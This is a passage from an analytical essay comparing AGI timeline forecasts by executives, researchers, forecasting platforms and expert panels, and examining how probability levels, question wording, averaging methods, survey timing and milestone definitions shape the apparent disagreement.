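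Executives' recent statements usually fit the 50% reading better. Amodei's wording has moved from "could" to "likely", and Hassabis's "two to three years" sounds like what he expects rather than the earliest date he can imagine. The 10% reading suits Amodei's 2024 essay and similar remarks.

An executive's date might also be a mode, the single most likely year. Todd points out that *AI 2027* presented a modal forecast, which was earlier than the corresponding median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 5% chance in each of the next 17 years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2034. That person could sincerely say "my best guess is 2027" while thinking that AGI will probably come later.

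### Why agreement at 10% means little

Researchers and executives may still have disagreed despite the gap of zero in the table's top row, because people with very different expectations can easily share a 10% date. These dates tend to bunch together because nobody can give a date in the past. In the individual answers published by the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023), two members gave AGI a 10% chance by 2026, but one had a 50% date of 2050 and the other 2060. Across the group, the standard deviation was about one year for the 10% date, nine years for the 50% date and 80 years for the 90% date.

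We also can't work out a median from a 25% date without assuming how spread out the forecast is. If 2027 is Amodei's 25% date and his forecast is spread like Metaculus's in July 2026, his median comes less than three years later, around 2030, and the gap between his median and the researchers' is still 17 years. If his forecast is spread like the researchers', his median is about 2042 and the gap is only five years. Someone who thinks AI progress is fast and fairly predictable probably has a narrow spread, so 17 years seems the better guess.

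Another way to measure the disagreement is to fix the year and compare probabilities. The HLMI curve is at roughly 15% in 2029. If Hassabis thinks AGI is more likely than not by then, he and the average researcher are at least 35 percentage points apart. This is a serious disagreement, though perhaps less dramatic than the 18-year gap in dates suggests. The curve is shallow around its midpoint, so a modest change in probability moves the date by many years. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for 32 narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average.

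### 80,000 Hours' table of 25% dates

The best-known attempt to compare groups at the same probability is a table by 80,000 Hours, which gives the year by which each group sees a 25% chance of AGI.

| Group | 25% date | When asked | Milestone | Basis of the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | 2026 | January 2025 | Unclear | Apparently inferred from statements without percentages |
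| Metaculus forecasters | 2027 | January 2025 | General AI | Published by the platform |
| Samotsvety | About 2029 | 2023 | Listed as the Metaculus definition | Inferred from about 28% by 2030 |
| AI researchers | About 2032 | 2023 | HLMI | Approximate point on the fitted curve |
| Superforecasters | 2047 | 2022 | Listed as the Metaculus definition | Median of 33 people's forecasts |

The entry for company leaders is the weakest because its 25% date of 2026 is 80,000 Hours' guess, not something the leaders said. The guess is reasonable, since according to the same article leaders expect AGI in two to five years, which from January 2025 means 2027 to 2030.

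The inference for Samotsvety is safer. The group's own average was 10% by 2026 and 31% by 2030, slightly above the figure 80,000 Hours used, and a straight line between those points reaches 25% at about the start of 2029. The superforecasters' date is 2047 in the table but 2048 in the article's text, a trivial difference. The text also gives a newer Metaculus figure, 25% by 2029 as of February 2026, which is two years away from the other Metaculus date on the page.

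Matching the probability makes a large difference for the platforms. The researchers' date is about 16 years later than Metaculus's at 50%, but only five years later in this table. The order of the groups also changes, with the superforecasters' date 15 years after the researchers'. However, the superforecasters made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released, and the researchers answered almost a year after its release. The milestone and the date of asking still vary in this table, so it can't show how much any two groups disagree.

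### Asking for a year or for a probability

Even at the same probability, the researchers' date depends on which of the survey's two question formats they answered. Some named the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI (the *fixed-probabilities* format), while others gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (the *fixed-years* format).

Adamczewski tabulates the raw answers, which allow a direct comparison of the medians.

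| Probability of HLMI | Years away, when people named years | Years away, when people gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 10 |
| 50% | 20 | 40 |
| 90% | 50 | More than 40 |

Respondents who had to supply a probability implied timelines twice as long as the other respondents did, at both 10% and 50% probability. The fitted curves show the same ratio, at 17 and 34 years. The published figure of 24 years combines the two question formats, so it doesn't describe either group very well.

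As with HLMI, the two ways of asking gave different results for the job of retail salesperson. About 85% of respondents who named years put the 50% date at 2043 or sooner, but among those who gave a probability for 2043, the median was only 50%.

It is unclear why the two question formats produce different answers. People asked about three years, 2033, 2043 and 2063, may think it sensible to give a low, a middling and a high probability, almost regardless of the milestone. People given three probabilities may choose round numbers, such as five, 20 and 50 years. Neither format is clearly better at measuring what people believe, and quite possibly many respondents had no firm belief.

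For a comparison with executives, though, researchers' answers given as years are clearly more suitable, because interviewers ask executives *when* AGI will arrive and executives answer with a year or a number of years. Researchers who answered in that form have a 50% date of 2040 on the fitted curve, or 2043 from the raw median. The gap from 2027 is then 13 or 16 years instead of 20. Using only the researchers who gave probabilities would make it 30 or 36 years.

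### How averaging shifts the curve

The survey date also depends on whether the analyst combines the researchers' individual curves by taking their mean, as Grace and colleagues do, or their median, as Adamczewski does. An example with five hypothetical researchers shows the difference.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI by 2030 | 0% | 2% | 5% | 20% | 73% | 20% | 5% |
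| HLMI by 2070 | 10% | 60% | 80% | 95% | 100% | 69% | 80% |

In 2030, the middle researcher gives only 5%, but one enthusiast lifts the mean to 20%. By 2070, one sceptic pulls the mean below the median. Adamczewski finds this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four named occupations. The median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it, so the median forecast looks more certain.

The choice of method hardly affects the 50% date. Adamczewski's method gives very similar median years to the original one when he keeps HLMI and FAOL separate. His 2073 date comes from merging them. The choice matters more for early dates. The 10% date of 2027, which matches Amodei's, comes from a mean that the most optimistic respondents pull earlier. The median respondent's 10% date was 2028 or 2033, depending on the question format, which leaves a gap of one to six years.

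No method of combining the forecasts is neutral. Averaging the *years* people named, instead of the probabilities, would put HLMI's 50% date more than a thousand years away, because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. Another method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to extreme views. Changing a pair of forecasts from 1% and 10% to 0.1% and 10% lowers it from about 3.2% to about 1.0%, but lowers the ordinary mean only from 5.5% to 5.05%. Adamczewski couldn't use it on the survey without altering the data, since many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100%. He describes his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low". Samotsvety, whose members disagreed much less, tried both kinds of averaging and got 2041 each time.

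It may be more useful to compare an executive with individual researchers than with their average. Of the researchers who named years in October 2023, about 15% gave a 50% date within seven years, or by 2030. Executives' views were therefore shared by a small minority of researchers at the time.

### What the others said in autumn 2023

The survey ran from 5 to 24 October 2023. Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Shane Legg two days after it closed, and Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* says that Legg expected AGI around 2028. EDRM's *Shane Legg’s Vision* (2023) adds that he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then and had first settled on that date more than twenty years earlier. The researchers' median date from the same month was 19 years later than Legg's.

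The nearest Metaculus figure is from July 2023, when The Decoder reported a median of October 2031 for general AI. Grace and colleagues give 2039 as the 2023 figure, but they take it from a review of forecasts, and it probably dates from the beginning of that year. The July median was about 15 years earlier than the researchers' median.

| Compared with researchers' 2047 | Date given in 2023 | Gap | Date given in 2026 | Gap |
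|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, general AI | October 2031 | 15 | November 2030 | 16 |
| Executives | 2028 (Legg) | 19 | 2027 to 2029 (Amodei, Hassabis) | 18 to 20 |

So the gap was already about this large in 2023. The Metaculus date has moved a good deal since then, but it is now only 11 months from where it was. The executive row uses only one man's date, which was unusually stable. Hassabis, for example, used to give later dates than he does now. Still, newer statements from the other two sources explain only about a year of the headline gap.

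### What researchers might say now

That comparison measures the disagreement in 2023. The disagreement could be smaller now if researchers have since moved towards the executives. But updating an old forecast can also make its date later. Suppose that seven of the ten percentage points the survey gave to HLMI by 2027 covered the time up to now. HLMI hasn't arrived, so a researcher who had learned nothing else since 2023 would drop those seven points and rescale the remaining 93 to 100%. Their new 50% date would be where the old curve reaches 53.5% (7 plus half of 93), some two to seven years after 2047.

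News between the 2022 and 2023 surveys moved researchers' dates much earlier. In 2023, even the question format that produced the longer wait gave 34 years, compared with 37 years for the combined 2022 result. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents results from the 2024 round, now two years old, and its subtitle ends with "sooner than we thought". But Todd reports that the median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem moved later, from an implied 2050 in the 2023 survey to about 2054 in the 2024 round.

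A rough range for the present is possible from a few simple assumptions.

| Assumed change since October 2023 | Researchers' HLMI date now | Gap from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2047 | 20 |
| As many years as Metaculus's date moved (one) | 2046 | 19 |
| The remaining wait shrank in the same proportion as Metaculus's (by nearly half) | About 2039 | 12 |
| A second 13-year jump, like the one after ChatGPT | 2034 | 7 |

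The third assumption is probably generous. Metaculus's wait fell from just over eight years to just over four, but three years of that drop were only time passing, which would shorten a 24-year wait by a much smaller proportion. The fourth assumption is possible after a year like 2026, though there is no direct evidence for it. Comparing an old survey with new statements probably accounts for one to eight years of the 20-year gap.

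The time of asking will matter more as the forecast dates get closer. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would choose over the best human research team was before 2029. By November, after METR had published its report on Anthropic, he, Lifland and their colleagues all thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027. Even Metaculus's July figure looks out of date compared with the November forecasts.

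### Which corrections work for executives

Because most executives give no percentage, only some of these corrections apply to them directly.

| Correction | Can it be applied to executives? | Effect on the 20-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| Same probability | Only by assuming a percentage, except for Legg | Leaves anything from 0 to 20 years |
| Same form of question | Yes, because they name years | Removes 4 to 7 years |
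| Same method of averaging | No, since one person's forecast needs none | Almost none at 50% |
| Same time of asking | Yes, because their statements have dates | About 1 year going back to 2023; 1 to 8 if researchers answered today |

The two effects can't simply be added. Subtracting seven years for the form of the question and eight for the survey's age would leave a gap of five years. But for researchers who named years, the initial wait was 17 years, not 24. Shortening that wait by nearly half gives a date of about 2035, which leaves a gap of eight years.

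Comparing Legg's date with the researchers' takes the least guesswork, because he and the researchers who named years answered the same kind of question, at the same probability, in the same month. His 50% date was 2028. Theirs was 12 to 15 years later, at 2040 on the fitted curve or 2043 from the raw median.

The milestones still differ. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg has since said he expects "full AGI", which covers exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI, or 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028. If he had held the same view in October 2023, his date for full AGI would have been six to 12 years earlier than the researchers' date for HLMI, which also requires machines to do the physical work.

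## When different groups are asked about the same milestone

Legg and the researchers gave their dates in the same month, but for different milestones. A cleaner comparison would be to give several groups the same definition and see whether their dates still differ. The Forecasting Research Institute came closest to doing this in spring 2026, when it asked LEAP's experts and superforecasters when AGI would arrive.

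### LEAP's AGI question

The eighth LEAP survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with how well people worked in 2025.
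2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Suppose an accountant's job consists of 50 kinds of desk task. The system has to do at least 45 of them better than nine out of ten accountants, and it can cost up to $500 for work that an accountant would do for $100. It has to meet the same standard in translation, fund management and every other occupation done mainly at a desk, so falling short in just one of them is enough to delay AGI.

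This should still be easier than HLMI in most respects. It leaves out physical work, allows the system to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job, and lets it cost more than a person. The human standard is high, but well below a Nobel Prize winner's. Amodei's powerful AI should therefore come close to meeting LEAP's definition, if it doesn't meet it outright. (A footnote in the same post describes the milestone as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is nearer to Amodei's standard.)

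Panelists first gave the probability of AGI before 2100, then the year they would expect it if it arrived by then. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

Those years are conditional on AGI arriving this century, so they aren't comparable with the survey dates for HLMI, which include the possibility that HLMI never arrives. Multiplying each percentage by 0.8 removes that condition.

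| By | Chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' overall chance reaches 50% when their original curve reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which is halfway between 2050 and 2065, or about 2057. If the superforecasters' answers have a similar spread, their overall chance reaches 50% in about 2054.

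These dates are approximate because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly. The expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median year. An expert who gave AGI a 45% chance this century has no 50% date before 2100, whatever year they named in the second step.

Even so, excluding physical work from the milestone didn't bring the experts' date close to the executives'. The LEAP experts' date of 2057 is 30 years after Amodei's 2027, compared with a headline gap of 20 years for HLMI. With the 2050 date, the gap would still be 23 years. The 2057 date is also ten years later than the one ESPAI's respondents gave for HLMI in 2023, although HLMI is the harder milestone on most counts and LEAP's experts had seen two and a half more years of progress.

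The word "occupation" may be part of the explanation. ESPAI's respondents gave far later dates for automating every occupation than for automating every task, and LEAP's definition also goes through the economy job by job. ESPAI also surveyed only AI researchers, whereas LEAP's panel began with 339 experts from a wider range of fields (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy.

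If ESPAI's respondents had moved their forecasts as far as the more generous assumptions in the previous section imply, they would now put HLMI somewhere between 2034 and 2039. LEAP's experts showed no sign of such early dates in spring 2026. When asked to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, they gave only slightly higher ratings than nine months earlier. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But this was half a year before METR's report on Anthropic, and the panelists may have changed their views since.

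### Forecasting what a panel will agree on

LEAP asked panelists to forecast whether, before 2100, more than half of its panelists would agree that AGI exists, rather than asking them directly when AGI would exist. The institute words some questions this way so that it can score them by counting votes, since nobody can look up whether AGI has arrived.

The trouble is that the answer then mixes a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. Suppose Clara gives AGI a 60% chance of existing by 2040. If it does exist, she thinks there is a 75% chance that most panelists will have accepted this by then. If it doesn't, she thinks there is a 5% chance that they will wrongly believe it does. Her probability of a majority is:

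0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.47

Clara's own 50% date for AGI is before 2040, but her correct answer to LEAP's question is after 2040. Doubts about the panel push the date later for people who think AGI is likely. But for years when AGI seems very unlikely, the possibility of a false alarm can raise the probability.

It is also unclear which panel respondents had in mind. The institute plans monthly surveys only through 2028, so anyone who answered "2050" had to imagine a vote by a panel that may not exist by then.

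It is hard to say how many years this adds. People already disagree about whether AGI has arrived, as Brockman's and Huang's remarks show, and a majority of economists and policy researchers might be slow to accept it. Requiring the system to be commercially available adds further delay if a company keeps its best model to itself. However, LEAP's definition is fairly specific, and a system that did nine-tenths of all desk work better than most professionals would be hard to overlook for long. A lag of a few years seems plausible, but it would have to be about three decades to explain the whole gap with Amodei.

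### The dispute over "rapid progress"

This kind of wording caused serious problems in an earlier LEAP question. In the first survey, in summer 2025, the institute described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. This scenario is close to powerful AI. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely it is used, and the AI can't cost more than a professional's salary for the same working time.

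Murphy and colleagues originally reported that experts, on average, gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance. The median for the rapid scenario was 20%, and the middle half of experts gave between 10% and 30%. Together with Amodei's forecast, these figures looked like the matched comparison that had been missing, with one date, one description of AI and a probability.

However, the experts were asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress, not how probable each scenario was. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared this with an election. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't give the candidate's chance of winning, which could be 70% or 90%.

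The blogger titotal calculated in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that someone who believes rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects the panel to be mostly but not entirely reliable, should answer about 35% if the scoring penalises squared errors, as LEAP's does. The best answer would be about 20% if the scoring penalised absolute errors. Few people would do this calculation in the middle of a long survey, and the question ran to three and a half pages. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it.

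The same reasoning also works backwards from the reported 23%. Suppose 90% of panelists would choose "rapid" if progress had been rapid, and 20% would choose it even if it hadn't. An expected vote share of 23% then implies only about a 4% chance of rapid progress. If only 10% would choose it wrongly, the implied chance is 16%. These error rates are invented, but they show that the experts may have thought rapid progress less likely than 23%, which would put them further from Amodei. If most of them misread the question and gave their own probability, 23% is about right as their estimate.

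By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected its paper and its announcement to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question's design because it allows scoring and separates a stubborn panelist's own opinion from their forecast of what their peers will conclude. They also argued that the error doesn't affect the paper's main findings, and titotal largely accepted this. But the error matters considerably for this comparison, because the question was the paper's nearest equivalent to an executive's forecast. titotal suggested asking for a plain probability first and adding a question about the panel for scoring, which would have kept the benefits of both.

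One of Bouchard's two other objections was that "best match" is a looser standard than reaching a scenario, since a world that falls somewhat short of the rapid description may still resemble it more than the others. The institute agreed to add this qualification. The looser standard may have a large effect. In 2026, LEAP's experts gave about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so it would be odd if they had seriously given a 23% chance to something very like powerful AI by 2030.

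The other objection was that respondents may take the "slow" scenario, the slowest on offer, as a baseline and shift all their answers upwards. In that scenario, AI can do about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Bouchard thought the scenario extremely unlikely by 2030. A LEAP researcher replied in November 2025 that some people thought AI had already reached that level.

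Murphy and colleagues were cautious about comparing the panel with company leaders. They wrote that "We cannot directly compare these claims to LEAP questions", although they thought the evidence clearly showed that experts expected less. They summarized the leaders as predicting human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, but the statements they list vary more than that. In one from August 2025, Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years, or 2030 to 2035. At the other extreme, Musk had put the chance that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%.

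### A tournament from before ChatGPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 avoided some of these problems by asking both groups about a list of tests. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams for four months and were rewarded for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar later collected the results about AI timelines.

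To count as "advanced AI" in the tournament, a system had to pass four tests. These were nearly the same as Metaculus's tests for general AI, but with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in place of the model car. The median date was 2046 among experts and 2060 among superforecasters.

The organisers also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. A follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023 used two further milestones. One was AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the world just as profoundly. The other was world economic growth of more than 15% in a single year.

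| Milestone | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI (four tests), 50% date | 2060 | 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| AI can replace all human labour, or the equivalent, by 2070 | 13% | 25% |
| World economy grows by over 15% in a year, by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% |

Both groups' answers varied greatly by milestone, but the experts expected every milestone sooner than the other group did. For each of the first three, the experts' forecast was either 14 years earlier or about twice as confident. The groups still disagreed after four months of argument, and better definitions would not have resolved the disagreement.

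The samples were small, though. In the first study, 23 or 24 experts gave a date for advanced AI, nine of whom specialised in the subject, and at most 15 answered the question about Bostrom. The follow-up had 58 or 59 experts and 78 superforecasters but did not reward accuracy.

The Bostrom question resembles LEAP's because it depends on someone's verdict instead of a test. A straight line between the answers for 2050 and 2100 puts the superforecasters' 50% date at about 2077 and the experts' at about 2056, which are 17 and 10 years later than the same groups' dates for advanced AI. Part of this difference must be because Bostrom could reasonably expect more of AGI than the four tests for advanced AI, so the difference is an upper limit on how many years the need for a verdict added.

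When the tournament ended, the Metaculus median for general AI was 2040, six years before the experts' date for advanced AI and 20 years before the superforecasters'. Metaculus's definition requires building a model car, which is probably harder than learning the game in the tournament's definition. If so, Metaculus forecasters would have expected the tournament's version by 2040 or earlier, and the gaps would have been at least as large.

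So "forecasters" covers groups with different views. Superforecasters qualify through their record, while anyone can join Metaculus, and people who think AGI is near may be more inclined to forecast it. Which group gives the earlier date also varies. In 2022 the superforecasters' date was 14 years later than the experts', but in LEAP's 2026 survey it was three years earlier. The experts were different people and the milestone had changed, so this doesn't show which group changed its view. But it is consistent with the change within LEAP's own panel, where superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact about twice as much as experts did in nine months.

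### Similar wording, different respondents

Forecasts differ most when surveys put similar questions to people from different groups. AI Digest, which publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, collected forecasts from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that helped review the results a year later, reports that half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. ESPAI's date for HLMI is 2047, which is 17 years after the AI Digest median.

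The two milestones may not be quite the same. Epoch AI quotes the ESPAI definition, "every task", and remarks that this seemingly includes robotics. But *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), the report by the people who ran the survey, gives the question as "every cognitive task". Respondents more likely saw this wording.

The form of the question also affects the gap. AI Digest asked for the year in which HLMI would reach a 50% probability. The ESPAI respondents who answered in that form had a raw median of 2043, so the like-for-like gap is 13 years, not 17. If the word "cognitive" accounts for up to five of those years, at least eight must come from the choice of respondents and the roughly 14 months between the surveys. About half of AI Digest's respondents gave HLMI even odds by 2030, compared with about 15% of ESPAI's.

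The respondents were unusual. AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter, its X account and personal contacts, and some probably took part because they followed well-known forecasters who did. Nearly three-quarters claimed some professional or academic experience of AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Three-quarters of all respondents thought there was more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. People with these worries are more likely to read a newsletter about rapid AI progress, and reading it may make them more worried.

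The respondents were optimistic about the pace of AI, but Epoch AI found that their median forecasts for the following year were mostly close on tests of AI research ability, and that they underestimated the revenue of AI companies by almost half. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later forecast the research test results about equally well. One reason is that people who agree about test scores can disagree about how much those scores matter, so someone may expect AI to do very well on every benchmark and still think it is decades away from doing people's jobs.

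A survey of AI safety leaders in February 2026 used a milestone much closer to FAOL. Before a meeting on existential risk, the organisers asked attendees when AI would be able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. As ESPAI did, they told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers had a median 50% date of 2033. Half of them gave a year between 2031 and 2036, and the latest answer was 2045.

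This milestone includes many physical jobs, and some respondents said that robots were the main reason their dates weren't earlier. One said their date would be one to three years earlier for computer work alone. Subtracting that from the median gives 2030 to 2032, three to five years after Amodei's 2027.

| Respondents | When asked | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI researchers who named years | October 2023 | HLMI | 2043 |
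| AI Digest's respondents | November 2024 to January 2025 | HLMI, probably cognitive tasks only | 2030 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | More than 90% of all jobs | 2033 |
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | 90% of the tasks in every desk job | About 2057 |

The surveys in the bottom two rows took place within three months of each other. The safety leaders' date is 24 years earlier than LEAP's, even though their milestone includes physical jobs and LEAP's does not. LEAP's question allowed no exceptions among desk jobs, required the system to be on sale and depended on a panel's vote. These conditions could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. The main difference is who answered. The meeting's organisers invited people who already thought that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and people who expect AGI in 2080 have less reason to spend their careers preventing such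 a catastrophe.

The choice of expert group therefore matters more here than the definition of the milestone. A writer can make experts appear to agree with executives by quoting the safety leaders, or to disagree by quoting LEAP.

### Whether working in the industry explains the difference

*Introducing LEAP* compares the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in LEAP's first three surveys. It compares two groups at a time, on every question where one answer clearly means faster progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. The institute found no sign that industry staff were consistently more optimistic, or economists more sceptical. If executives give early dates because they see unreleased models or have products to sell, their staff might be expected to do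 the same, and these results are some evidence that they don't.

The test is inconclusive for the companies whose heads give the earliest dates, because only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 expected much faster progress than the other 56, the group's median might not show it. The comparison also covers the 2025 questions, not the AGI question from 2026. Still, it suggests that working in the AI industry isn't enough to give someone a timeline as short as the executives'. Greenblatt's remark that he knew of few people at Anthropic who shared its official date also supports this, though he made it before the company's staff reported such large gains from AI in 2026.

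### How far definitions explain the disagreement

Sarma and colleagues conclude in their RAND review that unclear definitions cause "some, but not all" of the disagreement about AGI. They reason that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They trace the rest of the disagreement to three questions: whether larger versions of current systems will be enough for AGI, how quickly AI will spread through the economy, and how fast it will improve once it can help with its own development.

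This is an observation about the field, not a measurement. The review collected no data and doesn't estimate how much "some" is. Language models wrote most of the first draft, which the researchers then checked and revised. But its conclusion agrees with the better evidence from surveys. In the 2022 tournament, people shared a definition and had months to exchange arguments, yet their forecasts remained 14 years apart. LEAP's experts, whose definition left out physical work, were no closer to the executives than ESPAI's researchers had been.

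The second of RAND's three questions is partly a matter of definition, because a milestone's definition can specify whether adoption counts. The other two reflect disagreements about how AI works. Someone who thinks current methods lack an essential ingredient will give a late date whether asked about powerful AI, LEAP's AGI or HLMI.

No published study appears to have asked researchers, platform forecasters and executives the same AGI question. 80,000 Hours lists the groups in one table, but each answered a different question. The tournament covered experts and superforecasters, and Metaculus forecasters answered a near-copy of one of its questions. LEAP includes staff from leading AI companies but doesn't report answers from their executives. Matching an executive's date to the same milestone therefore depends on someone else's interpretation of an essay, interview or post.

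Amodei could remove much of that guesswork by giving the probability he assigns to LEAP's AGI before 2100 and the year he would expect it. Hassabis, Altman and a sample of Metaculus forecasters could answer the same two questions in a few minutes. The answers would be more useful if the institute also asked everyone when such a system will exist, leaving the vote out of the question.

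## Narrow milestones that experts and executives have both dated

Executives haven't publicly answered LEAP's question about AGI, but some have made forecasts about mathematics, programming and jobs, and LEAP has asked its panel about similar things. These forecasts need much less interpretation than a date for AGI, because they don't depend on what a company head means by "intelligence". Some of the dates have also passed, so we can compare them with what happened. The comparison between executives and the panel is still inexact, because they sometimes forecast related but different things.

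### A Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved problems and offered $1 million for solving each. Mathematicians had solved only one by the summer of 2025, when LEAP asked 277 experts how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" another. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median answers of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A straight line between the last two reaches 50% in about 2038. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

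Hassabis had already dated the same milestone in January 2025, when he said that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half", which means by July 2026. He turned out to mean the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. LEAP's more optimistic respondents often cited his remark as strong evidence. One expert instead cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about such problems.

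Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that OpenAI released a solution to Navier–Stokes in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one. The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians had verified it with several checkers by the next day.

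Hassabis's window closed about two months too early, and a rival company released the solution. The experts' 50% date was about 12 years too late. The researchers ESPAI surveyed were even further off on a similar question, with medians of 2050 or later in the 2023 and 2024 rounds.

The platforms' forecasts fell in between. A Metaculus question by the member isinlor (2020) asks when the next Millennium Prize Problem will be solved, whether by a human or a machine. A copy of the page saved in November 2025 or later lists a median of September 2031. A much stricter question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its median was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered. Alpöge's proof doesn't meet that standard, because he guided the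 work and released code instead of a journal paper.

His role also matters for LEAP's question, which counts AI's help only if the result was "likely not producible without AI". MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account of the work. He steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This sounds like substantial assistance, but it is unclear whether he would eventually have found the missing idea alone. People probably couldn't have written the formal proof unaided, since Williams thinks it is longer than all the Lean code humans have ever written.

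The experts' dates may have been late partly because of the prize rules. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and in the only case so far it waited more than seven. Many of LEAP's less optimistic respondents argued that this made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible, whatever AI could do. If every expert had added seven years for the wait, their 50% date for the mathematics itself would have been about 2031, still five years late. But a single early success can't show that 10% by 2027 was a bad forecast, since events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten.

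### Ninety per cent of code

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it by March 2026. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research that November, judged that the 90% forecast hadn't come true, though he called the situation somewhat complicated. At Anthropic, AI was probably writing more than half of the code that engineers committed to the company's projects, and a larger share of throwaway scripts.

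Anthropic has since reported that AI wrote over 90% of the company's code in September 2026, so Amodei's forecast came true there about a year after his window ended. This doesn't show when the forecast comes true for the whole industry, because Anthropic is one company, and its engineers build the model and have every reason to use it. If a company writes 1% of the world's new code, going from no AI-written code to 90% raises the worldwide share by less than one percentage point.

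The share of code AI writes is also not a good guide to how much work it is doing. In autumn 2025, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them only 20% to 40% faster, even though it was writing so much of their code. A model can produce thousands of routine lines while a person spends the day deciding what the program should do.

LEAP's closest forecast is for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that the problems change over time. Still, under the question's rules, the final result can't now fall below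 33%.

The experts therefore predicted a date about five years too late for a programming test, while Amodei's date for a measure of how much people use AI was at least a year too early. These errors are in opposite directions, but they concern different milestones.

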